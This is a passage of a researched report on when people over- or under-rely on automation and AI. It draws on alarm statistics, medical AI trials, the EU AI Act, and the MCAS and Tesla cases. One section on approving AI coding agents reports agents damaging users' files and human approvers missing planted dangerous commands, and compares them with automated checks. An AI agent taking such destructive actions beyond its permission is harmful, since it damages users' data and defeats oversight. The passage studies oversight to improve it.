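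An organisation can usually change a rule faster than it can replace software, so it makes sense to restrict the use of a faulty system while waiting for a fix. But requiring human approval will not help much if the approver sees only the system's conclusion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some of these practices. The requirements that matter most for reliance apply to high-risk systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants or AI in certain medical devices.

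Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, and with the authority that the controllers at Shady Grove lacked.

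When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separation matters because a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

Article 14 does not mention under-reliance, although helping people interpret the output correctly could reduce it. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since the fullest briefing Skitka tested reduced only commission errors.

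Neither article's duties apply yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. It also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers said the earlier duty was too burdensome, particularly for smaller companies.

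| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Since February 2025; enforced since August 2026 |
| Human oversight and staff competence for high-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain uses, transparency rules and duties for makers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These parts do not specify how an employer's staff should check a machine's advice. An employer could probably satisfy the literacy duty with a suitable course, without measuring whether its staff rely on AI appropriately.

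High-risk systems already in use when the oversight duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that installs fracture software in 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged could therefore use it indefinitely without having to meet Article 26.

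## Where should staff time, alarms and money go?

Every check that a procedure requires takes time from something else, and people in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures mainly when they had other work to do. A manager can therefore undo good training by adding a duty. Suppose a hospital teaches its doctors a thorough way to check the fracture software. The check adds 30 seconds to each X-ray, so a doctor who reads 120 X-rays a day needs another hour. If she gets no extra time, and the hospital then asks her to answer calls from the wards, she will probably shorten the check, because nobody will notice straight away.

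Before hiring more people, an organisation should look at how many alarms and cases it sends to the ones it has.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm that catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in only 1% of normal cases seems excellent. But suppose that only one case in 1,000 has a fault. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 1% of the 99,900 normal cases, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The general formula is:

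Share of alarms that are real = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of cases with a fault, h is the share of faults the alarm catches, and f is the share of normal cases in which it sounds. Because normal cases are so much more common, f matters far more than h. Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving f would raise it to 16.5%. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the false alarms that lead to disuse often arise because the people setting the alarm did not consider how rare the condition was.

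The setting is the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to trigger the alarm. The table compares the same alarm at four thresholds, assuming that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in normal cases and a second bell curve of the same width in faulty ones.

| False alarm rate | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
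| 5% | 99.9 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 48.5% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89.2% |

### The best threshold for the pair

Suppose a missed fault is as serious as 1,000 false alarms. Judged by itself, the alarm then does best at the 1% setting, where one missed fault and 999 false alarms are equivalent to about 2,000 false alarms. At the 0.1% setting, the six missed faults alone are equivalent to 6,000.

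But an alarm is useful only if somebody answers it. Suppose operators who get 1,098 alarms, nearly all false, answer 60% of them, while operators who get 194 alarms, about half of them real, answer 95%. If neither group can tell which alarms are real before answering, the first deals with 59 of the 100 faults and the second with 89. The 1% setting would do better only if operators answered more than 90% of its alarms.

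*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) used signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, to study how a person and an automated monitor perform together. According to Dzindolet and colleagues' summary, the alarm threshold that gave the best performance from the monitor alone did not give the best performance from the monitor and person together. An organisation therefore has to test thresholds with its own operators, at their normal workload, instead of accepting the setting that looks best in the manufacturer's trials.

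The stricter setting also saves time. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff spend about 92 hours per 100,000 cases at the 1% setting and 16 hours at 0.1%. But the stricter setting misses six faults instead of one, and random checks would almost never find six faults among nearly 100,000 cases with no alarm. If those faults could be disastrous, the organisation should use some of the saving for another safeguard, such as a second sensor of a different type.

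### Telling operators what an alarm means

Operators also respond better when they know how often an alarm is right. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the cry-wolf effect.

People learn partly from experience how often an alarm's warnings are real. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that when more of an alarm's warnings were real, people more often acted on them without checking and less often looked for other evidence. In Schuler's own experiments, people who were told how likely a warning was to be real adjusted only slightly faster than people who were not. But those participants saw the outcome of one trial after another. An operator who hears an alarm twice a year has little chance to learn how often it is right, so the information should help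 her more.

How alarm accuracy is described may matter too. An operator who hears that 91% of alarms are false may conclude that she can ignore them. She could be told just as accurately that a case with an alarm is 90 times as likely to have a fault as the average case, and that answering every alarm turns up one fault for every 11 checks. At five minutes per check, finding a fault takes 55 minutes, which is worthwhile if a fault could destroy the plant.

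A graded alarm shows operators how strong the evidence is for each warning. Suppose the alarm shows red when the evidence passes the 0.1% threshold and amber when it passes only the 1% threshold. About half of the 194 red alarms would be real, compared with only about five of the 904 amber ones. Operators could answer red alarms at once and leave amber ones until they had time. With a single alarm, they would have to treat all 1,098 warnings as equally urgent.

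Showing people three levels of probability may be enough. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people use an AI system's help to judge whether statements were true. People who saw one of three probabilities, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did about as well as people who saw the system's exact estimate. People who saw no estimate did significantly worse.

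### Why a person and a machine can do worse together

Many organisations have a person review every case with the machine's advice in view. This takes the most staff time and does not always produce the best decisions.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The system used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, and readings took about 4% longer with them. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the system lacked. Someone who combined that information correctly with the system's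 predictions would have done better than the system alone.

When the radiologists combined the system's predictions with their own judgement, they gave the predictions too little weight, which is under-reliance. They also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the predictions and their own judgement were based on the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate the chance at 30%. The system also estimates 30%, based on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she treated it as independent evidence, she would calculate 62%. The radiologists did not raise their estimates that much, because they gave the system so little weight. But when the system put the chance between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered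 them. The predictions helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Dividing the cases

If people combine the evidence badly, an organisation can have the machine decide some cases and people decide the rest. In the table's invented example, the software is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays. It is right on 98% of those, but on only 70% of the other 300. A doctor takes 2.8 minutes per case, the average in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

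| Who decides | Correct on the 700 confident cases | Correct on the 300 uncertain cases | Total correct | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 686 | 210 | 896 | None |
| Doctor alone | 644 | 255 | 899 | 47 hours |
| Doctor with software on every case | 665 | 246 | 911 | 47 hours |
| Software on confident cases, doctor alone on the rest | 686 | 255 | 941 | 14 hours |

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of cases between radiologists and the system for their data, assuming that a reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than about $100, the system should decide nearly every case alone. If it cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the system's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the system's help.

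A similar division was the most accurate in the fact-checking experiment. The AI system handled the cases it was confident about, and people handled the rest. Showing people the system's estimate for those remaining cases added almost nothing to accuracy. The best division depends on the model. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, far fewer cases should go to people, and that leaving every case to the model would be almost as accurate as the best division.

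Dividing cases works only if the software's confidence predicts its accuracy well. In the table, the software is wrong on 14 of the cases it decides alone, and no doctor sees them. Doctors would need to read a random sample of all the cases the software decides alone. Where the law requires human oversight, the hospital may not be allowed to divide cases this way at all.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

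An organisation can also have a person review every case and use automation to select which cases a second person also reviews. The MASAI trial tested this in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

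Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, before the next one is due or within two years. The detection rates come from a systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

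| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive than the table suggests. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio, so it showed that AI did not raise the rate unacceptably, but it did not show that AI lowered it.

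Radiologists who worked with AI did well in MASAI, which seems to contradict the chest X-ray experiment. However, the trial changed two things at once, so the improvement may have come from the software's marks, from concentrating second readings on high-risk women, or from both. It also had no group that relied on the software alone. The review describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in which single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support and recalled about as many women, so a radiologist with AI can do better than a radiologist alone. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did AI alone, within the trial's margin. A hospital therefore cannot rely on research on a different task to decide how to divide cases between radiologists and AI. It has to compare the arrangements using its own software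 and staff.

### Reviewing what AI systems produce

Screening programmes get roughly the same number of images whether or not they use AI. But when AI writes the material people have to check, the amount of checking grows with the amount it writes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The measure of output was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

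| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and nearly all the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

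This is not clear evidence of over-reliance, because the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The missing reviews may have been ones that would have caught little, or the automated reviews may have replaced them well. However, developers mainly reverse changes whose faults are noticed soon, and the researchers had no data on later failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output, including deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

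Some companies give the checking to their most experienced staff. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This puts expertise where the organisation needs it, but changes then have to wait for the people with the least time to spare.

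### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running commands on a computer, can ask for approval far too often for a person to think about each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because if 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

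Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

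The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, and it did not report how many harmless commands the check or the testers would have blocked. Still, the difference between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that asking a person to approve every action adds little to a good automated check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

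Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, though some may have wanted a different approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and marking irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving each action. Suppose an engineer gets 200 approval requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 100 minutes. Reviewing ten plans for five minutes each would take half as long, leaving 50 minutes for the few actions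 that could do lasting damage.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks before they tire and choosing reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved. The software company's reviewers did benefit, because they were developers working under the same target for completed changes.

### Choosing what to pay for

An organisation can test whether staff lack time by planting the same kinds of failure at the normal workload and at half of it. If staff catch many more at half the workload, the organisation should hire more reviewers or give each one fewer items. If they catch no more, extra reviewers would probably make the same mistakes, and the money should go on training or redesign. Staff who don't know how the machine fails need training. If they know but can't see the evidence in time, or have stopped answering alarms because so many are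 false, the system needs redesigning.

Better automation helps most when over-reliance is the main error. If staff accept 40% of wrong advice, a machine that gives half as much wrong advice will roughly halve their commission errors, as long as they don't start checking less. If under-reliance is the main error, much of the improvement is lost because staff reject the better advice too. A hospital whose doctors resemble those in the chest X-ray experiment would gain more from teaching them to combine the system's evidence with their own, or from dividing cases between the doctors and the system, than from buying a slightly more accurate system.

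The organisation can then compare the options by cost per error prevented, after subtracting any new errors each option causes. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 X-rays a year at $10 each. A second reading of every X-ray would cost $100,000, or $2,000 per error prevented if it prevented 50. A second reading of only the 1,000 most doubtful X-rays would cost $10,000, or about $333 per error prevented if it prevented 30. A $15,000 course that prevented 20 errors would cost $750 per error prevented. The hospital should start with the doubtful X-rays and then measure again before paying for the course, because the second readers may already be catching some of the errors that the course would have prevented.

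## When should automation be deployed, changed or withheld?

The basic test for deploying automation is whether people lose less through errors with it than the same people would without it. A hospital should apply this test before it buys fracture software, and again whenever something important changes. Comparing second readings with a training course doesn't replace the test, because that comparison assumes the hospital will keep the software.

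### The expected-loss test

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It requires four things: how often each misses a failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and what each outcome costs or gains. The method can also compare different modes of automation, so an organisation can add the person and machine together as a third option. For each option:

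Expected loss per case = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the share of cases with a fault, m is the share of faults missed, and f is the share of normal cases wrongly treated as faulty. M and F are the costs of those two errors.

Suppose the hospital tests its doctors and applies the results to 1,000 X-rays, of which 200 show a fracture.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with software |
|---|---|---|
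| Fractures missed | 38 (19%) | 16 (8%) |
| Healthy bones treated as broken | 64 (8%) | 96 (12%) |
| Total errors | 102 | 112 |
| Weighted loss if a missed fracture is ten times as serious | 444 | 256 |

The software prevents 22 missed fractures but adds 32 false alarms, so it increases the total number of errors. The hospital should not reject it for that reason alone, because it is worth using if a missed fracture is more than about 1.5 times as serious as a false alarm. The hospital should also count the price of the software, the extra reading time and any loss of unaided skill against using it.

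### An aid that gives advice about ice

The same test works for advice that is sometimes wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis may cause the stall she is trying to prevent. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that showed what to do.

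Pilots stalled in 30.00% of encounters without an aid, 18.08% with accurate advice and 88.89% with inaccurate advice. In every 100 encounters, accurate advice therefore prevented about 12 stalls and inaccurate advice caused about 59. The aid has to be right about five times for each time it is wrong just to break even:

Break-even accuracy = (W − U) / (W − R) = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 83%

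U is the loss without the aid, R the loss when the aid is right and W the loss when it is wrong.

| Accuracy of the aid | Expected stalls per 100 encounters |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30.0 |
| 70% | 39.3 |
| 80% | 32.2 |
| 90% | 25.2 |
| 95% | 21.6 |

The calculation's most important assumption is that pilots rely on the aid in the same way whatever its accuracy. In practice, they might check a more accurate aid less and learn to ignore a less accurate one. Greater reliance would barely change the break-even accuracy here, because pilots who received wrong advice already stalled nearly nine times in ten. If they stalled every time, the break-even accuracy would rise only to 85%. Greater reliance could have a large effect with an aid that people still check. If wrong advice had at first led to stalls in only 40% of encounters, the break-even accuracy would have started at 46% and risen to 83%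 as pilots stopped checking.

The calculation also treats every stall as equally serious and assumes the aid makes its mistakes in ordinary encounters. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong advice was particularly harmful in unfamiliar icing conditions, where a real aid may well be wrong most often. Finally, the unaided stall rate comes from only nine pilots. If the true rate were 25%, the aid would have to be right 90% of the time; if it were 35%, the aid would have to be right only 76% of the time.

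### Why no single accuracy figure is enough

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for a general accuracy threshold above which automation helps performance. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether automation had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the score to the automation's accuracy. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

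Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the FAA in *Separation Management*, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used effect sizes instead of statistical significance and estimated the threshold at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies had found any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without those two studies, the researchers could not have calculated a threshold.

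The aid's accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was right 67% of the time greatly improved performance. In an experiment on controlling drones, people did no better with an aid that was right 80% of the time than with no aid.

By the break-even formula, a threshold of 70% means that a wrong answer does about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the icing study, the ratio was nearly five. An aid may help people even when it is wrong more often than right if they can easily spot its mistakes, but being right 99% of the time may not be enough when one mistake could destroy an aircraft.

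Accuracy also depends on which cases the testers count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on converging paths, was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Its accuracy was above their interval when they included a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they left all such pairs out. For the same reason, if one case in 1,000 has a fault, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time.

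### How much of the task to automate

An organisation can often choose how much to automate. A machine can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared more automation with less. They counted automation as "more" if it covered a later stage in this sequence or gave the machine greater control within a stage.

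More automation went with better performance while it worked (an average rank correlation of .51) and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−.34). It tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of what was happening. The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −.90. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that ran the AutoCAMS experiments, so this figure is much less reliable than it looks.

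The icing study gives the boundary some independent support, because wrong advice did more harm when the display gave commands than when it reported the icing condition. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays that report the condition may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's defence of such findings, doubt that the findings predict performance in complex workplaces.

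The correlations come from rankings, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not its size. An organisation still has to use its own figures in the expected-loss test. Suppose one design only displays an analysis and has routine losses of 20 a year, while another chooses the action and has routine losses of 10. A breakdown causes a loss of 50 with the first design and 200 with the second. If there is one breakdown every 20 years, the second design has the lower expected loss, at 20 a year against 22.5. If there is one every five years, it has the higher expected loss, at 50 a year against 30.

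### Comparing the pair with the machine alone

Even when a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, the machine alone may do better still. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier analysis. The table shows the average differences in standard deviations.

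| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The second row is less certain for generative AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone. The researchers themselves also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

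In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
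|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The poor average is therefore stronger evidence against that arrangement than against combining people and AI in general. In the 2026 analysis, arrangements that divided the work between people and AI tended to do better, but this comparison was exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways.

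*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports another exception to the average. People who ordered stock with help from both a standard ordering algorithm and a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives. In one, a person used the algorithm's recommendation without the model, and in the other, the model used it without a person.

An organisation therefore has to measure all three options on its own task. It should be cautious about a result that favours the machine alone, because a test of average accuracy may not include the rare failures that a person is there to catch.

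### Human oversight as a reason to deploy

Many laws allow automated decisions as long as a person oversees them. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argued that they have two flaws.

First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

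The second flaw is that a promise of oversight makes a poor system seem acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to the person using it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If officials trust an algorithm only when staff override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

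One argument for deploying automation before people can oversee it well is that the results may still be better than the status quo. People using AI spotted fake hotel reviews less accurately than the AI alone, but much more accurately than people without it. An organisation that waited for good oversight would have kept the least accurate of the three options. Delay also harms the people whom the existing system serves badly.

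This reply works best when somebody has measured the existing system and its mistakes are easy to reverse. It is weaker when the errors fall mainly on one group, because a better average can hide worse treatment of that group. It also does not address Green's objection that governments should not use some algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights, however accurate they are.

Under both positions, an organisation needs evidence that the algorithm improves on people's unaided decisions, and it cannot count oversight as a safeguard just because a procedure mentions it. In the expected-loss test, the value of a human check is only the errors it has been shown to prevent, minus those it adds.

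European law does not settle how much oversight is enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring effective oversight, not just a person's presence, but notes that a threshold is hard to specify without an agreed measure of "safe enough". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. This shows that oversight often failed, but not that the AI did harm, because the clinicians might have made more errors without it.

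### MCAS and the pilots' response

Boeing's safety case for MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on pilots to correct the system if it pushed the nose down by mistake. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found in 2019 that it had simulated only the unwanted nose-down movement, without the faulty sensor or the alarms that came with it.

A 2020 investigation by the US House of Representatives described an internal Boeing document, which recorded that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds but that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. Boeing therefore needed to know how many crews would take longer than ten seconds when several alarms were sounding, rather than how long a typical reaction took. The two accidents, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people.

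The expected loss is very sensitive to this assumption. If a false activation happens once in a million flights, the accident rate is one in a billion flights when one crew in 1,000 fails to recover, but one in three million when one crew in three fails. Professional training does not make it safe to assume that crews will recover. Kahn and colleagues compared Boeing's and Airbus's approaches to design and concluded that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among people as highly trained as pilots.

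During development, Boeing increased the most that MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. This made a slow response by pilots much more dangerous, so Boeing should have tested pilots again with the complete failure.

The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a likely stall, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA also required simulator training. The redesign makes false activations rarer and gives pilots more time to respond to those that still occur, so safety depends less on fast reactions.

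Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request. Because the charge was about deception, the case did not decide what evidence a manufacturer needs before it relies on pilots to correct a fault.

### Tesla and the driver's attention

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, and its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system also handles city streets. Both depend on a driver who keeps watching the road and can take over at once while the car does most of the driving.

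*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies disagree about how partial automation affects drivers' workload, though some found that drivers looked away from the road much more.

Similar crashes continued after the 2023 recall, which strengthened the alerts for inattentive drivers. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*), but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. A month earlier, a member of Congress had urged the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to act on misuse of Tesla's systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*,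 2026).

NHTSA is also examining the automation itself. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, it upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas to an engineering analysis. The agency is studying whether Full Self-Driving detects when glare or dust has reduced its cameras' view, and whether it then warns the driver properly. If a warning came too late, even an attentive driver would have little time to respond.

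In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million. In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). Prosecutors later charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*). Holding a driver responsible may be justified, but it does not show that drivers in general can do what the system requires of them.

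None of these cases shows whether drivers crash more or less often with the system than without it. To find out, researchers have to compare crash rates in similar driving. In the invented example below, motorways account for half of the manual miles but 90% of the automated miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Motorways | City streets | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
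| Driving with automation | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The automation's crash rate is 20% higher on both kinds of road but more than a third lower overall, because it does most of its driving where crashes are rare. A company that published only the last column would give drivers a reason to trust a system that makes them less safe.

### Making the decision

The organisation can now work through five questions in order. It should use the pessimistic end of its estimates, especially for how people will respond when the automation is wrong.

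| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Do people with the automation have a lower expected loss than people alone in every important type of case, and does the automation alone do no better? | Deploy it |
| 2. Is their loss lower only in certain conditions, which staff or the machine can recognise in advance? | Limit it to those conditions |
| 3. Could a design change remove the main source of loss? | Redesign it and test again |
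| 4. Does the automation alone have the lowest expected loss, counting its rare failures, and does the law allow it to work alone? | Automate fully, and check a random sample |
| 5. Have all the other answers been no? | Withhold it |

Suppose an icing aid is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions, which make up 80% of encounters, and 70% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If the stall rates from the experiment apply to both, pilots who always use the aid will stall in about 25% of encounters. This is lower than the 30% rate without the aid, so a test that measured only the average stall rate would support using the aid everywhere. But in unfamiliar conditions the aid raises the rate to 39%. If the aid can detect those conditions and give no advice in them, the overall rate falls to about 23%.

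If neither the aid nor the pilots can recognise unfamiliar icing in advance, the manufacturer could replace the aid's commands with a display of the icing condition and test again. The third question matters most when the automation is accurate but people cannot notice its mistakes in time.

Full automation needs stronger evidence than the other choices because no person will be there to catch a type of failure that the tests left out. The organisation can first run the automation without acting on its output and compare its answers with staff decisions. This safely measures the automation's performance, but it does not show how staff would respond to its advice. To learn that, the organisation needs a simulator, or a small trial in which another safeguard limits the damage from any errors.

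An organisation should withhold automation if it cannot run such a trial safely and the possible harm is irreversible. If the possible harm is small and the existing service is poor, it can reasonably start a limited trial on weaker evidence, with a fixed date for deciding whether to continue.

### When to test again

The decision depends on error rates and the consequences of errors, which can change, so the organisation should write down which changes will trigger a new test. The clearest triggers are a new version of the software and any increase in what it can do without approval, as happened with MCAS. Others are a new group of users, a different mix of cases, a heavier workload, and an accident or near miss of a type the tests did not cover.

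Accuracy can also fall unnoticed. The operator should set the trigger for action well above the break-even point, because a small sample may not reveal a decline until the aid has already begun to do harm. If the icing aid is right 95% of the time and breaks even at 83%, the trigger could be 90%. A sample of 200 encounters should contain about 10 errors at 95% accuracy and about 20 at 90%.

People's habits may change just as gradually, so the organisation also needs to test staff on a regular schedule, with and without the automation. If staff have begun to accept more wrong advice, the automation may no longer improve their results, even if it is as accurate as before. The organisation should compare their unaided results with the original baseline to check whether their skill has declined.

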